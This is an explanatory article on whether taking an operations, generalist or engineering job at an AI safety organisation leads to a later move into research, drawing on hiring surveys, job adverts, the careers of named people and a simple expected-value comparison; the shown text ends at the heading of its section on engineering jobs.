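# Entering AI safety through operations or engineering roles, then moving to research

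## The strategy, the jobs involved and how hard they are to get

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to stop advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. People in the field work at AI companies, nonprofit research groups, think tanks, government institutes, and organisations that train and fund others in the field. Many newcomers hope to do research. Some who cannot get a research job, or do not feel ready for one, take a job at a safety organisation in operations, as a generalist or as an engineer, hoping to learn the field and move into research later. Nobody appears to have measured how often this succeeds, so arguments about it are based on career advice, employers' accounts of how they hire, a few small interview studies and the careers of people who tried it.

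### What people in these jobs do all week

Operations staff keep an organisation running by handling finance, hiring, events, office management and executive assistance. Much of this work is recruitment. *The Safe AI Forum is hiring an Operations Associate/Specialist* (Harsimran, 2025) advertises a job at a nine-person nonprofit that brings together AI scientists from different countries. Harsimran expected the new hire to spend about 40% of their time running hiring rounds, 30% on internal systems and 30% on administration. At GovAI, an AI policy think tank with offices in London and Washington, the *Hiring Associate* sends a work test to fifty candidates, collects the results, reminds colleagues to grade them and keeps thousands of candidate records in order. At Palisade Research, a nonprofit that briefs policymakers on AI risks, the *Operations Generalist* processes invoices, helps colleagues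 with visas and manages supplier contracts.

*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (Kairos and Constellation, 2026) divides operations work into hard and soft. (Kairos is a nonprofit that trains newcomers to the field; Constellation runs a co-working space and training programmes in Berkeley.) Hard operations covers specialist functions such as finance, law and human resources, where professional expertise matters most. An experienced professional can usually fill these roles without knowing anything about AI safety. Soft operations covers programme management, talent management and similar work, where knowledge of the field matters more than a specialism.

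Organisations hire generalists for a broad mix of non-research work, sometimes with research tasks as well. The title alone is a poor guide to the work. Palisade's generalist does the invoices. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, intends its *People Operations Generalist* job for a mid-level human resources professional, which makes it hard operations despite the title. At Kairos, a generalist on special projects may do anything from organising events to making grants. Chiefs of staff, who take work off a leader's hands, do equally mixed work. In *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026), one describes writing job descriptions and approaching candidates for a new organisation, and another describes handling her principal's email and helping search for a chief executive.

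On the research side, a research engineer builds systems and runs experiments, and a research lead chooses the questions and directs the work. A research manager plans, supports and supervises other people's research without being its main author. According to *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (2026), a career review by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, research managers set goals, sort out logistics and review papers, and they need some knowledge of the research but less than the researchers have. The role overlaps with soft operations, and Kairos advertises one of its jobs as "Research Manager / Generalist".

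### Four premises

What the newcomer wants from the first job goes by two names. Context is working knowledge of AI safety: its arguments, its organisations, who works where and what they are trying to do next. Career capital is wider and takes in skills, contacts, credentials and reputation, anything that improves a person's later options. The strategy then comes down to four claims:

1. The first job is easier to get than a research job.
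2. It gives the person context and contacts.
3. Context and contacts raise the person's chance of a research or policy job.
4. When the time comes, the person still wants to move and the employer allows it.

Each of these depends on the one before it. If the first happens but a later one doesn't, the person is left in an operations job. Some people would be happy there, but it is not what they set out to do.

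### Are operations jobs easier to get?

Kairos and Constellation give the most quoted reason to think so. They drew on two years of running talent programmes, their own hiring and about 30 conversations with senior leaders over six months. Fellowships are programmes of some months in which newcomers do supervised work, and employers often recruit from them. Kairos and Constellation expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, against about 300 in seven programmes for other kinds of work. They also reported that adverts for research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants, while adverts for non-research jobs draw hundreds of applications but often only 0 to 5 from people who meet the core requirements. Someone who meets those requirements therefore has much better odds than a qualified applicant for a research job.

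But the low number counts only people who already meet the core requirements of commitment to the mission, general competence and "meaningful AI safety context". The non-research jobs that Kairos and Constellation mainly had in mind demand more context than an introductory course provides, and someone following the strategy is still hoping to acquire that context. The number also rests on experience and anecdote from organisations that Kairos and Constellation do not name, and they published it while inviting applications to their own new residency for generalists. It may still be right, but it is a poor estimate of the competition that an outsider faces.

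The seven programmes behind the figure of 300 train journalists, founders of organisations, policy staff for Washington and Brussels, communicators and organisers of university groups. None of them mainly trains operations staff. By the same estimate, the existing routes into fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) lead to only 5 to 10 generalist hires a year.

Other employers describe a larger pool of candidates. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 leaders and recruiters already in it. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single special projects job. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance immediately. That figure and the "0 to 5" probably count different things, since a candidate can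 look excellent on paper and then fail a question about the organisation's priorities, or fail at the work. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in its work trials. Jobs still stayed open for months, and some employers preferred leaving a post empty to risking a wrong hire.

Entry to research is also hard. GovAI's *Director of Operations* will oversee selection for a fellowship whose yearly applications have grown from roughly 500 to more than 15,000 in three years. GovAI takes a little over 100 fellows a year, so about 150 people apply for each place. SPAR, a large programme in which newcomers work on research projects under a mentor, accepts a much larger share of applicants. Kairos, which runs it, received 6,000 applications for a round in the second half of 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500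 people, or about one in twelve. But a fellowship is only a training place. MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known research fellowships, interviewed employers and found that many talented junior researchers are arriving but organisations lack the capacity to take them on and develop them.

The 670 applicants for one special projects job and 150 for one GovAI fellowship are not enough to establish whether operations is an easier or harder way in. Few applicant counts for junior operations jobs have been published, and a single case may not be typical. Raw totals also mean little now that AI tools have made applying so easy. Kairos reported that many of the additional SPAR applications were of lower quality.

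### The jobs that teach context also demand it

The division between hard and soft operations is a problem for this strategy. Running a fellowship or recruiting researchers teaches people a lot about the field, but employers want them to know it already. Payroll work doesn't require that knowledge and may not teach much of it. Pineapple Operations' 2022 guide to operations jobs in effective altruism, the movement from which much of AI safety grew, quotes a staff member who had left another job for one of these organisations. They found the work, ordering supplies and managing projects, no different from operations anywhere else.

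The harder operations jobs require experience in a profession. According to the notice for *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, a panel held in May 2026, Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, hired its people and operations manager from outside the field. She had already worked for a consultancy, a large online retailer and the Singaporean civil service. GovAI does not require prior exposure to AI governance even for its director of operations, who will lead a team of 13. This helps experienced managers, but recent graduates who want to become researchers rarely have a professional qualification such as accountancy.

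A few junior jobs require neither a professional background nor knowledge of the field. For its hiring associate, GovAI lists familiarity with the field only as "nice to have" and cares most about unusual precision in repetitive work. It suggests the role for people one to three years into a first job in administration, recruiting or customer service, and offers £74,000 to £85,000 in London. This is about as accessible as jobs in the field get, though someone moving records between stages of a hiring round may not learn much about AI governance.

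80,000 Hours gives three reasons why employers insist on AI safety context for senior operations and strategy jobs. First, growing an organisation takes many judgement calls, and a team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years will spend its money and time differently from an ordinary charity. Second, mission-driven teams want colleagues who share the mission. Third, teaching someone the context takes time that overworked staff are reluctant to spend. Senior generalists therefore face what 80,000 Hours calls a "chicken and egg" problem, because recruiters look for people who have shown good strategic judgement in AI safety, and there are few places outside the field to show it. Employers expect less context for jobs with clear limits, such as building a human resources or IT system.

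Employers may also want junior staff to understand strategy because of the jobs they could hold later. A former head of AI Safety ANZ, a regional group, argued this in the comments on *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026), a study based on eight accounts from people who run and staff safety organisations. He said an employer who hires someone without this understanding must either limit that person's promotion prospects, which is awkward, or risk them being promoted into a job whose decisions they are unsuited to make.

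People disagree about how long it takes to acquire context. Several participants in that study thought a competent senior professional could reach a working level in weeks, and one described a hire with no AI safety experience who did so and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. A commenter doubted this could happen without a lot of individual mentoring. If context takes weeks to acquire, employers who require it are asking for too much, but a year in operations is also a slow way to get it. If it takes years, the operations job is more useful as training, and employers have better grounds for refusing to hire people without context.

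In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of safety organisations said how they thought people should skill up. They repeatedly mentioned the introductory courses run by BlueDot, a training organisation, and a handful of research and policy fellowships. People who want operations jobs and people who want research jobs therefore start by applying to many of the same programmes.

Applicants without contacts face the same problem as those without context. Four participants in the eight-account study said personal connections were the most common route to a hire, and all but one of the rest implied it. Only the work test helps applicants without connections, and it dominated hiring for operations jobs regardless of employers' views on context.

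### The shortage is of senior people

Most reports of a shortage concern people with years of management experience. 80,000 Hours reports that in two surveys of safety organisations, the hardest jobs to fill were chief operating officer, chief of staff, director of operations and senior programme or people manager. Participants in the eight-account study saw no shortage of motivated junior people who already had the right connections. The hiring managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who could lead work independently and "hit the ground running". The shortage does help junior people indirectly once they are hired, because some employers have given up on recruiting outside managers and promote their own early-career staff instead.

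In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes spending six months on two unpaid projects for safety organisations, taking courses and going to a conference where people told her the field needed her skills. She had promising leads but no paid contract. One commenter replied that if demand were truly huge, nobody would have to work unpaid for months, and that people should speak of a shortage of "highly skilled generalists". This is a single case, and six months is not long for a career change, but the commenter's wording fits the surveys better than the broader claim of a shortage of generalists.

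So the first premise holds only for some people. It looks strongest for someone with a thin research record who already knows the field and has visibly got things done in it, for example by running a university group or organising events. That person may be one of the five. For an applicant with neither knowledge of the field nor a profession, there is no good evidence that an operations job is easier to get than a place on a research programme, and SPAR's one in twelve may well be the better option.

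Some non-research jobs are short of applicants because the people who could do them would rather do research. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, has struggled to find enough technical grantmakers because it looks for people who could succeed in research, and most of them do not want to leave it, according to *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*. A capable would-be researcher could face less competition for technical grantmaking jobs, but the hiring standard is not much lower.

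The market is also changing quickly. Kairos grew from three staff in January 2026 to twelve by about September and was advertising ten jobs, four of them for generalists, with base salaries starting at $105,000. The residency it launched with Constellation took 27 people in its first summer, and MATS added a track for founders and fieldbuilders. Kairos also reported that many more people had begun to switch from research to generalist work. These people already know the field, and they will be applying for the same junior jobs.

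## The case for starting in operations

The case for starting in operations depends on whether a year or two of booking venues, running hiring rounds and paying invoices teaches a newcomer much about AI safety and introduces them to the right people. The best-known argument that it does comes from 80,000 Hours' *Operations management*, an older career review that draws on a 2017 survey and input from 12 people who had done this kind of work, often as leaders. 80,000 Hours concedes that many operations jobs, especially junior ones, are not ideal for career capital, and claims only that they are better than many people think.

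### How the job builds career capital

Operations staff deal with almost everyone in an organisation. An executive assistant answers a senior person's email, represents them at less important meetings and learns to predict what they will want. A project manager at an academic institute has to understand the research well enough to write grant applications and arrange conferences. People who handle the finances may talk to donors. Although this work isn't research, after a year of it a person should know who works on what and which projects the leaders care about.

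People also get responsibility early in a small organisation that is growing quickly. Malo Bourgon, then chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, told 80,000 Hours that staff there were always trying to "eat" their superior's job. He took over whatever work he could from the executive director, and the office manager was trying to take over all of his. Good managers are scarce in the field, so people who turn out to manage well rise fast. Some employers also prefer operations staff who could later switch to other work.

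Every organisation needs operations staff, so someone whose research plans fail can still work in operations. 80,000 Hours also considers the work good training for founding an organisation, and thinks people who want to stay in this field progress significantly faster inside it than in a company. Staff at these organisations make decisions in unusual ways, such as roughly estimating a project's expected effect in numbers, and a corporate job offers little practice at this and few contacts in the field. Experience at a prestigious company, however, helps people get jobs in more industries.

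### Five people who started in operations

80,000 Hours supports the argument with five careers.

Tara Mac Aulay joined the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences for the effective altruism movement, as head of operations and became its chief executive. She joined at a senior level and already had operations experience. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission*, her employer was sending her to overhaul dozens of failing stores when she was 16.

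Malo Bourgon joined MIRI in 2012, soon after a master's degree in engineering, and worked as a program management analyst. He organised its first research workshops, set up its process for getting visas and built its fundraising systems. By the time MIRI made him chief operating officer, he was also representing it in meetings with government agencies and AI companies. He held that post for about seven years, and later wrote that he had gradually taken over much of what a chief executive normally does. When he became chief executive in 2023, MIRI announced that its board was giving him and its two senior researchers separate budgets to fund technical research, because the three disagreed about which directions were promising.

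Kyle Scott started as a personal assistant at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), then a research institute at Oxford University, and became a manager at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, where he hired and managed operations staff.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also began at FHI, as an academic project manager. From 2011 to 2014 he managed an Oxford programme on the impacts of future technology. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he became executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in October 2014.

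Carrick Flynn's path is the closest to what a newcomer following the strategy has in mind. He flew from the United States on four days' notice to take a three-week temporary contract as FHI's office manager. About two years later he was assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of FHI, and was doing research management. He recalled that at FHI "you can pick up a huge amount through osmosis". But he warned that his route was not necessarily a good model to encourage and was unlikely to be typical, because he had a strong CV. CSET's staff profile, *Carrick Flynn*, lists a law degree from Yale and public interest work in eight countries.

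All five moves ended in leadership or management rather than a job as a researcher, and 80,000 Hours itself advises people whose goal is research not to start in operations. Two of the five later moved into research. Flynn became a research fellow at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, where he wrote about export controls on chipmaking equipment. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has a doctorate in genomics, now directs a research programme on AI, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's staff profile, *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, lists papers by him on AI governance. The office manager's contract and the project manager's job probably don't account for everything that followed.

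The five are also among the 12 people whom 80,000 Hours consulted. An adviser who asks leaders how they got their positions will hear about promotions. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many of the assistants and office managers who began in the same years stayed in those roles or left. The cases show that rapid promotion was possible in a few very small organisations in the 2010s, but a newcomer can't use them to estimate how likely it is.

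### Promotion from within

Newer evidence suggests that promotion is still common. According to the 2026 review by 80,000 Hours, many employers promote their own junior staff instead of recruiting outside managers. One expert would accept a candidate with several fewer years of management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions such as how to set a budget if advanced AI might arrive soon. One nonprofit planned to grow from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year, which would create many new posts above the junior level.

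This supports the second premise better than the five careers do. Employers who see both groups at work treat what their junior staff have learned as worth years of experience elsewhere. That would make little sense if junior staff learned only administrative tasks such as payroll.

These are management posts, though. MIRI filled several at once when it reorganised in 2023. Alex Vermeer, who had long worked in operations with Bourgon, became chief operating officer, and Jimmy Rintjema, who had gradually taken over finance and human resources since 2015, became chief financial officer. But MIRI hired its research manager from outside, choosing Lisa Thiergart, a computer scientist with several years in machine learning research and eight months of alignment research at MATS. This is only one appointment, but it is consistent with 80,000 Hours' remark in the older review that research management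 often requires graduate study. Flynn, who moved into such a job from the front desk, had a Yale law degree.

### From project management into policy research

Three further careers come closer to what a would-be researcher wants, and all three led to work on AI policy or governance.

Markus Anderljung joined GovAI in 2018 and worked as a project manager. He had previously run the effective altruism organisation in Sweden and worked as a management consultant, and he had two degrees from Cambridge. In *AMA*, a 2020 question-and-answer session, he said that he handled budgets, contracts, visas and the office, but also supervised fellows, gave researchers detailed feedback, engaged with policymakers and occasionally co-wrote papers. GovAI was hiring a second project manager, and he expected that person to start with operations, recruitment and events, then take on policy and research management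 as they "absorb more context". Anderljung himself went further in that direction. He became deputy director, advised the UK Cabinet Office on AI regulation while on secondment, and was GovAI's head of policy by the time CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, appointed him as an adjunct fellow. GovAI's *Markus Anderljung* now lists him as Director of Policy and Research, with many publications.

Haydn Belfield joined CSER in January 2017 as an academic project manager and still works there. In CSER's *Meet researcher Haydn Belfield*, he recalls that the advert asked for experience of policy, fundraising and research, all of which he had. He had worked for Labour members of parliament and co-written a report on existential risk commissioned by the Finnish government. In early 2019, Future of Life Institute's *BAGI bios* (2019) still listed him only as a program manager. In *Haydn Belfield*,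 he describes himself as both research associate and project manager for the whole period, with more than 40 publications. He has since started a doctorate in international relations. He was able to build up his research without leaving the management job.

Rosie Campbell had studied physics and computer science and was a research engineer at the BBC when a coach at 80,000 Hours pointed her to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. She became assistant director there in 2018. In Future of Life Institute's *Rosie Campbell*, she describes the move from technical work to operations and management as a risk. In Knowledge Distillation's podcast interview *Inside OpenAI's trust and safety operation*, she says she stayed a couple of years, then moved to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works on responsible AI, and later to OpenAI, where she wrote usage policies and helped set up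 monitoring. She then joined OpenAI's policy research team, roughly five years after moving into operations, and worked on tests for dangerous capabilities. She has since returned to management as managing director of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have moral status.

These careers are evidence that people can move from operations to research, at least in governance. But each of the three could plausibly have applied for research jobs directly, and two of them had jobs that mixed administration with policy or research almost from the start. Anderljung himself complained that people use "operations" to mean "not-research", which lumps together very different work. GovAI later advertised another mixed job, *Policy Team Project Manager*, in which the new hire would work closely with Anderljung, help with policy engagement and boost the policy team's research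 output. A newcomer can expect to learn far more about policy in that job than in one sending out work tests, even if both are advertised under "operations".

### A year of organising policy events

Lucie Philippon's experience is probably closer to what most newcomers would get. She left a software engineering job in 2023 to look for work in AI safety. From January 2024 to February 2025 she organised two international policy events, which were a two-day seminar for the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council and a side event at the AI Action Summit in Paris. In *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy operations*, Philippon (2025) calls this work "a pretty typical operation job". She sent invitations, dealt with suppliers, wrote checklists and kept track of tasks. Some of her documents were "research-like", but they covered questions such as whom to invite and which venue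 to use. Her knowledge of AI safety was mainly useful early on, when she planned the schedule and the guest list.

By the end she considered herself quite good at event planning, far better at managing a difficult project alone, and "somewhat better at policy research". Then she took a break and went to the San Francisco Bay Area to make contacts and look for a new project.

Philippon did some policy research in this period, but through a fellowship. According to *Lucie Philippon*, a profile from MATS's summer 2024 programme, she studied how investors influence leading AI companies' behaviour and was considering a more technical role for 2025. In July 2024 she also published an introduction to French AI policy. The events job may have helped her get the fellowship, though she does not say so. She had little supervision in that job and had to learn the work against a deadline, and her advice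 to her past self was to accept it only with a guaranteed amount of mentoring each week. Anyone taking operations work to learn should probably ask for the same.

Her contacts also helped her get the job. Her employer told her he hired her mainly because she was recommended by the director of CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation where she had volunteered. Doing small jobs for people who could see the results got her into the field within months, which is what supporters of the strategy are counting on. But the job was in operations, and her account doesn't show the same approach getting her from operations into policy.

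### What policy employers lack

Employers in governance say they need people who combine knowledge of policy with direct experience of government, which this kind of work rarely provides. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and they identified this combination as the main skills gap in governance. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy in practice. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and MATS Research concluded that people need internships and mentorship inside government to acquire it. Only a minority of the interviews covered governance, so the finding is tentative.

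Someone who organises a summit event meets officials but does not learn how a ministry drafts a regulation. Anderljung learned about government at the Cabinet Office and Belfield in Parliament, neither through operations work. A newcomer who wants to work on policy would learn how government works more directly from a junior job in a government department or a legislator's office than from two years of running events at a safety organisation.

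The same interviews showed growing demand for what MATS Research calls Amplifiers, people who support research, manage projects across several organisations and turn technical work into action, especially in governance. Someone in operations who has run a difficult international event has already done part of that job. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, commented that the governance version also requires technical knowledge and the ability to get ideas carried out inside government.

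## The case against: why operations seldom leads to research

In its older review, which defends operations work as career capital, 80,000 Hours also warns that "one transition that doesn't normally work is from operations into research". The review draws on evidence from 2017, and 80,000 Hours admits that parts of it may be out of date, though in an update from around 2021 or 2022 it maintains that the broad points stand. In 2026, it was still referring junior readers to the review as "a great place" to start learning about operations. A bigger weakness than the review's age is that the warning is a single sentence, with no reasons and no count of the people who had tried.

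*Building the field of AI safety* (Gertler, 2026), a newer 80,000 Hours review, makes a similar claim and does give reasons. Gertler writes that people generally find it easier to move from research or policy into fieldbuilding than to move back, because fieldbuilders work across many areas without going deep into any, produce little they can show an employer, and get less guidance from experienced colleagues. Fieldbuilding is broader than operations, but it includes planning events and running fellowships, which a newcomer in soft operations would do. Gertler is trying to persuade people to take these jobs, so he has no motive to exaggerate the drawback.

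### What research employers look for

Supporters of the strategy assume that context and contacts improve a person's chances of a research job. The best evidence on this comes from MATS Research's interviews with employers. The employers had few people to supervise beginners and could not risk a hiring mistake, so they relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a strong endorsement from a colleague with an established reputation. They found this more informative than credentials, job interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use because professors praise all their students so highly.

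Operations staff work beside respected researchers every day, but those researchers can only vouch for what they have seen. A researcher who has watched someone run a hiring round well can recommend that person for similar work. MATS Research suggests that a useful reference would cover research taste, speed, communication and independence. A good office manager can demonstrate the last three. Research taste is the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, and MATS Research thought it perhaps the hardest skill to cultivate. People presumably acquire it by choosing projects, getting some of them wrong and finding out why. Operations work doesn't give much practice at this.

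Employers said that even a three-month research fellowship is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. An operations employee who helps with a literature review on Friday afternoons will have far less evidence that they can do independent research.

The MATS interviews have limits. MATS chose the organisations itself and summarised its impressions without counting answers. It also runs a fellowship of the kind it describes as a crucial hiring pipeline, and it asked for donations in the same post. Still, the point about references is plausible, and it suggests that someone in operations should try to get references based on research work. Anderljung's mixed job at GovAI gave his colleagues a chance to judge his research. Writing one paper with a respected researcher would probably help a would-be researcher more than two years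 of overhearing good conversations.

### Where the time goes

Writing a research paper takes long stretches of concentration, and operations work breaks the day into small pieces. Zijdel (2025), in *Operations in AI Safety*, describes a year as programme and operations manager at Catalyze Impact, which helps people found AI safety organisations. The job included building a system to score applicants, interviewing them, dealing with a venue, processing reimbursements, following up on feedback surveys and handling data protection. No single task was especially difficult, but it was hard to do them all reliably while constantly switching between them. Zijdel calls this shallow work "the opposite of doing research" and considers the skills very different.

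Zijdel advises operations staff to plan for at most 80% of their capacity, because something will always go wrong. They therefore can't rely on the remaining fifth as time for reading papers. Work can also run into the evening, as when someone starts a five-minute task at 5 pm to help a colleague and notices at 8 pm that they are doing ten different things.

Pineapple Operations gives harsher examples from 2022, including a flooded building, a venue that had to be set up in ten days, and teams that worked ten or more hours a day, seven days a week. It also quotes an operations lead at the Center on Long-Term Risk who comfortably worked about 40 hours a week, with evening work only for scheduled events. But even in the calmer job, someone who wanted to learn machine learning would have to study mostly after work, and Pineapple Operations warns that staff at small organisations may not have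 time for classes.

In jobs that mix operations and research, operations will probably take priority, because an organisation can postpone a background paper but has to run payroll on time. Pineapple Operations tells applicants for these jobs to ask what share of their time will really go to research.

Someone who spends two years in operations could also find that the junior research job they were preparing for no longer exists. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of the execution, and to care more about research taste and strategic judgement. Gertler, however, thinks the social and entrepreneurial skills that fieldbuilders learn will be hard to automate, which is a reason to value the first job more for its own sake.

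### Employers want people who will stay

Even if someone in operations finds time to study and still wants to move into research, their employer may have no research position to offer. Pineapple Operations notes that some organisations have little room for growth into other roles, and a team with four researchers may not need a fifth.

Some employers try to screen out operations applicants who hope to move into research. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on AI and biosecurity policy, says in its *Operations Associate* job advert that the role is "probably not right for you" if your goal is to move into policy research. CLTR wants someone who hopes to build a career in operations or project management. This is only one advert, but it discourages exactly the plan that a newcomer following this strategy would have.

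A sensible reason for such a preference is that an employee who leaves takes knowledge and relationships with them. Tanya Singh, then executive assistant to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at FHI, made this point in a podcast interview by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Tanya Singh on ending the operations management bottleneck in effective altruism*. She thought organisations needed people with long careers in operations. She also said, in favour of the strategy, that operations staff can absorb ideas from across a field, while researchers have to shut out everything except their own problem. But the employer benefits most from that broad knowledge if the person stays in operations.

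Other employers are more flexible. Forethought, a small research organisation, tells applicants in *Operations Associate / Manager* that someone who excels at one part of the job, or at an adjacent function, can move in that direction. Its examples of next steps include a founding operations post in a new organisation and a more ambitious version of the same role. Both would be good promotions but would make the person's CV look more like an operations specialist's.

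People who plan to leave operations may stay in it even when they change employers. It is not obvious that they stay in any one job for long. In a question-and-answer session in February 2021, one operations worker had heard complaints of high turnover, because senior posts can be very stressful and junior ones boring. But their experience qualifies them for operations jobs almost anywhere, so the easiest next job to get is usually another one in operations. Some people do move into other work. Vaidehi Agarwalla, one of Pineapple Operations' main authors, lost motivation as an operations manager after the initial learning period, talked to her managers and moved into product management at the same company, which had a job that suited her.

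### Cheaper ways to learn the field

The strategy looks less attractive if people can acquire context without spending a year in operations. Several leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship can provide enough context for a job outside technical AI research, if the applicant is talented or has spent one to three years building a relevant skill (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*).

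This somewhat weakens the case for the strategy, because a course may give newcomers to policy and generalist jobs the context they would have gotten from operations. Technical research was the exception, presumably because those employers want technical ability that neither an introductory course nor an operations job provides. For policy jobs, the leaders thought one to three years of general policy experience was plenty, such as understanding legislation, contributing to public consultations and legal work. They also strongly urged applicants to publish their work, and a newcomer can write a blog post or build a small tool without a job in the field.

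"Several" out of 38 may be a small minority, and Kairos and Constellation want much more context than a course provides. A course also introduces people to fewer potential colleagues than a year in the office would. But someone who mainly lacks knowledge should probably try the course first.

The direct route is also hard. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* is by someone who tried to enter AI policy while finishing a master's degree. They sent a senior Canadian official summaries of safety research every couple of weeks and got a summer internship in government. After graduating, they applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, including posts advertised only internally, and did not get a single interview. Experienced people struggle too. Of the 18 professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, seven no longer felt able to keep investing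 in the move. Not all of them were aiming for research, so this isn't a failure rate for research applicants. An applicant who gives up after a year may have no job in the field, while someone in operations at least has one.

### Stuck, or no longer interested?

In October 2025 a former co-director of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, which supports people entering the field around Cambridge, argued that trying a job outside research doesn't "lock you in". The writer had done technical research in machine learning and some experimental physics, and almost turned down the co-director job. They planned to return to research after a year, perhaps through a doctorate. Instead they found they preferred running projects and managing people, and a year later they were managing the team, hiring, programmes and events of a larger AI safety organisation.

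This is a good argument for trying the work, but it doesn't show that people can return to research afterwards, because the writer never tried to. Someone with a research record can also return to research more easily than a newcomer can enter it. And the job was to lead an organisation, which is very different from assisting with someone else's hiring round.

The story does expose an ambiguity in 80,000 Hours' warning. Two people who planned to become researchers may both be working in operations five years later. One has been turned down for every research job they applied for, while the other enjoys operations and has stopped applying. Only the first is stuck. For the second, the operations job was a successful test of what they wanted to do, but both would be counted as failures if success meant becoming a researcher.

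In *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations*, Eli Nathan, who had then worked in operations for a year, reported that several people in similar jobs told him they missed academia or research. He wrote that the work was often challenging but rarely stimulating in the way university had been, and that it followed the organisation's needs rather than what was most interesting. Nathan doesn't say how many of these people had tried to return to research, so his account doesn't show whether any had tried and failed.

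People also leave research without losing interest in it. In the 2026 study based on eight accounts from safety organisations, one participant described researchers who became managers out of duty, although the work did not especially suit them. They learned on the job how to manage people, with help from courses and AI tools. Research managers often came from past fellowship cohorts. Organisations that need managers evidently recruit researchers, so a newcomer who starts in operations may compete for research management jobs with people who already have research experience.

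One exception to this pattern is Kairos's fellowship for students who organise AI safety groups at universities. Gertler reports that most participants so far have gone on to pursue research, although their experience suited them to fieldbuilding. He regards this as a loss to fieldbuilding, but it is encouraging for would-be researchers because it shows that organising events and recruiting members need not put people off research. However, the participants were students who could continue their studies while they organised, which is much harder to do with a full-time operations job. Gertler also doesn't say how many of them got research jobs.

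### Why success stories don't give a rate

Flynn, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Anderljung, Belfield and Campbell all moved from operations or project management into research or policy work. Five successes would be a rate of 50% if ten people had tried, but only 2.5% if 200 had. Nobody has counted the people who tried, and those who failed are much harder to find because organisations don't publish staff profiles of people who left.

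80,000 Hours also gives no numbers to support its warning. It may have seen many attempts fail, or it may only have seen few people make the move. For years it has advised aspiring researchers not to start in operations, and those who listened never tried. Moves would then be rare even if the route worked fairly well for people who attempted it.

The newer interview studies don't fill the gap. *New talent is coming to AI safety* did not separate people who had already moved into the field from those still trying, and it raises the question of whether doing so would have changed its findings.

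A useful study would follow everyone hired into junior operations jobs at, say, 20 safety organisations in one year, including those who later left the field. Researchers would ask them at the start whether they wanted to do research, then ask after three and five years whether they had applied for research jobs and whether they still wanted one. The study would also need a comparison group of people with similar CVs who applied for research jobs directly, because Flynn, for example, might have become a policy researcher without ever running an office. Researchers could reconstruct the later careers from public profiles fairly easily, but people's memories of what they had wanted five years earlier would be less reliable.

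### A worked comparison

Without a measured rate, a newcomer has to guess. A simple calculation shows which guesses matter most. Suppose someone already has an offer of an operations job. Let a research job be worth 1 to them, the operations job *v*, and whatever they would do outside the field *w*. The chance of reaching research through operations is *p*, and the chance of reaching it by applying directly is *q*. The expected values are:

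- Operations first: *p* + (1 − *p*)*v*
- Direct attempts: *q* + (1 − *q*)*w*

In this invented example, *p* is 0.1, *q* is 0.25 and *w* is 0.3, so the direct route is two and a half times as likely to lead to research.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Operations first, for someone who values the job at 0.8 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.82 |
| Operations first, for someone who values the job at 0.3 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 | 0.37 |
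| Direct attempts | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3 | 0.475 |

The person who likes operations should take the job, although it makes research less likely. This holds even if *p* is zero, since 0.8 is still more than 0.475. The person who would only tolerate operations should apply for research directly. Doubling *p* to 0.2 changes neither answer, because their scores for the operations route become 0.84 and 0.44, which are still above and below 0.475. With the original numbers, the two routes are equally good when *v* is about 0.42, and the disputed transition rate matters much only for people near that value.

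Someone could also try research first and take an operations job if that fails. If their *v* is 0.8, this option is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85, slightly more than accepting the offer now. But that assumes a similar job will be available later. If the chance of that is below about 92%, and the alternative is still worth 0.3, accepting the present offer is better.

The calculation leaves out salary, the time each route takes and the possibility that *v* will change, as it did for the co-director in Cambridge. Most people also can't know *v* before they have done the work, but they can test it with little commitment. 80,000 Hours suggests a side project, an internship or a trial period, and many people enter operations by volunteering at a conference. A few days of solving other people's problems with badges and room bookings should give them some idea of how they would feel about doing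 operations for years, though it won't reveal their chance of becoming a researcher.

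## Engineering jobs as a way into research

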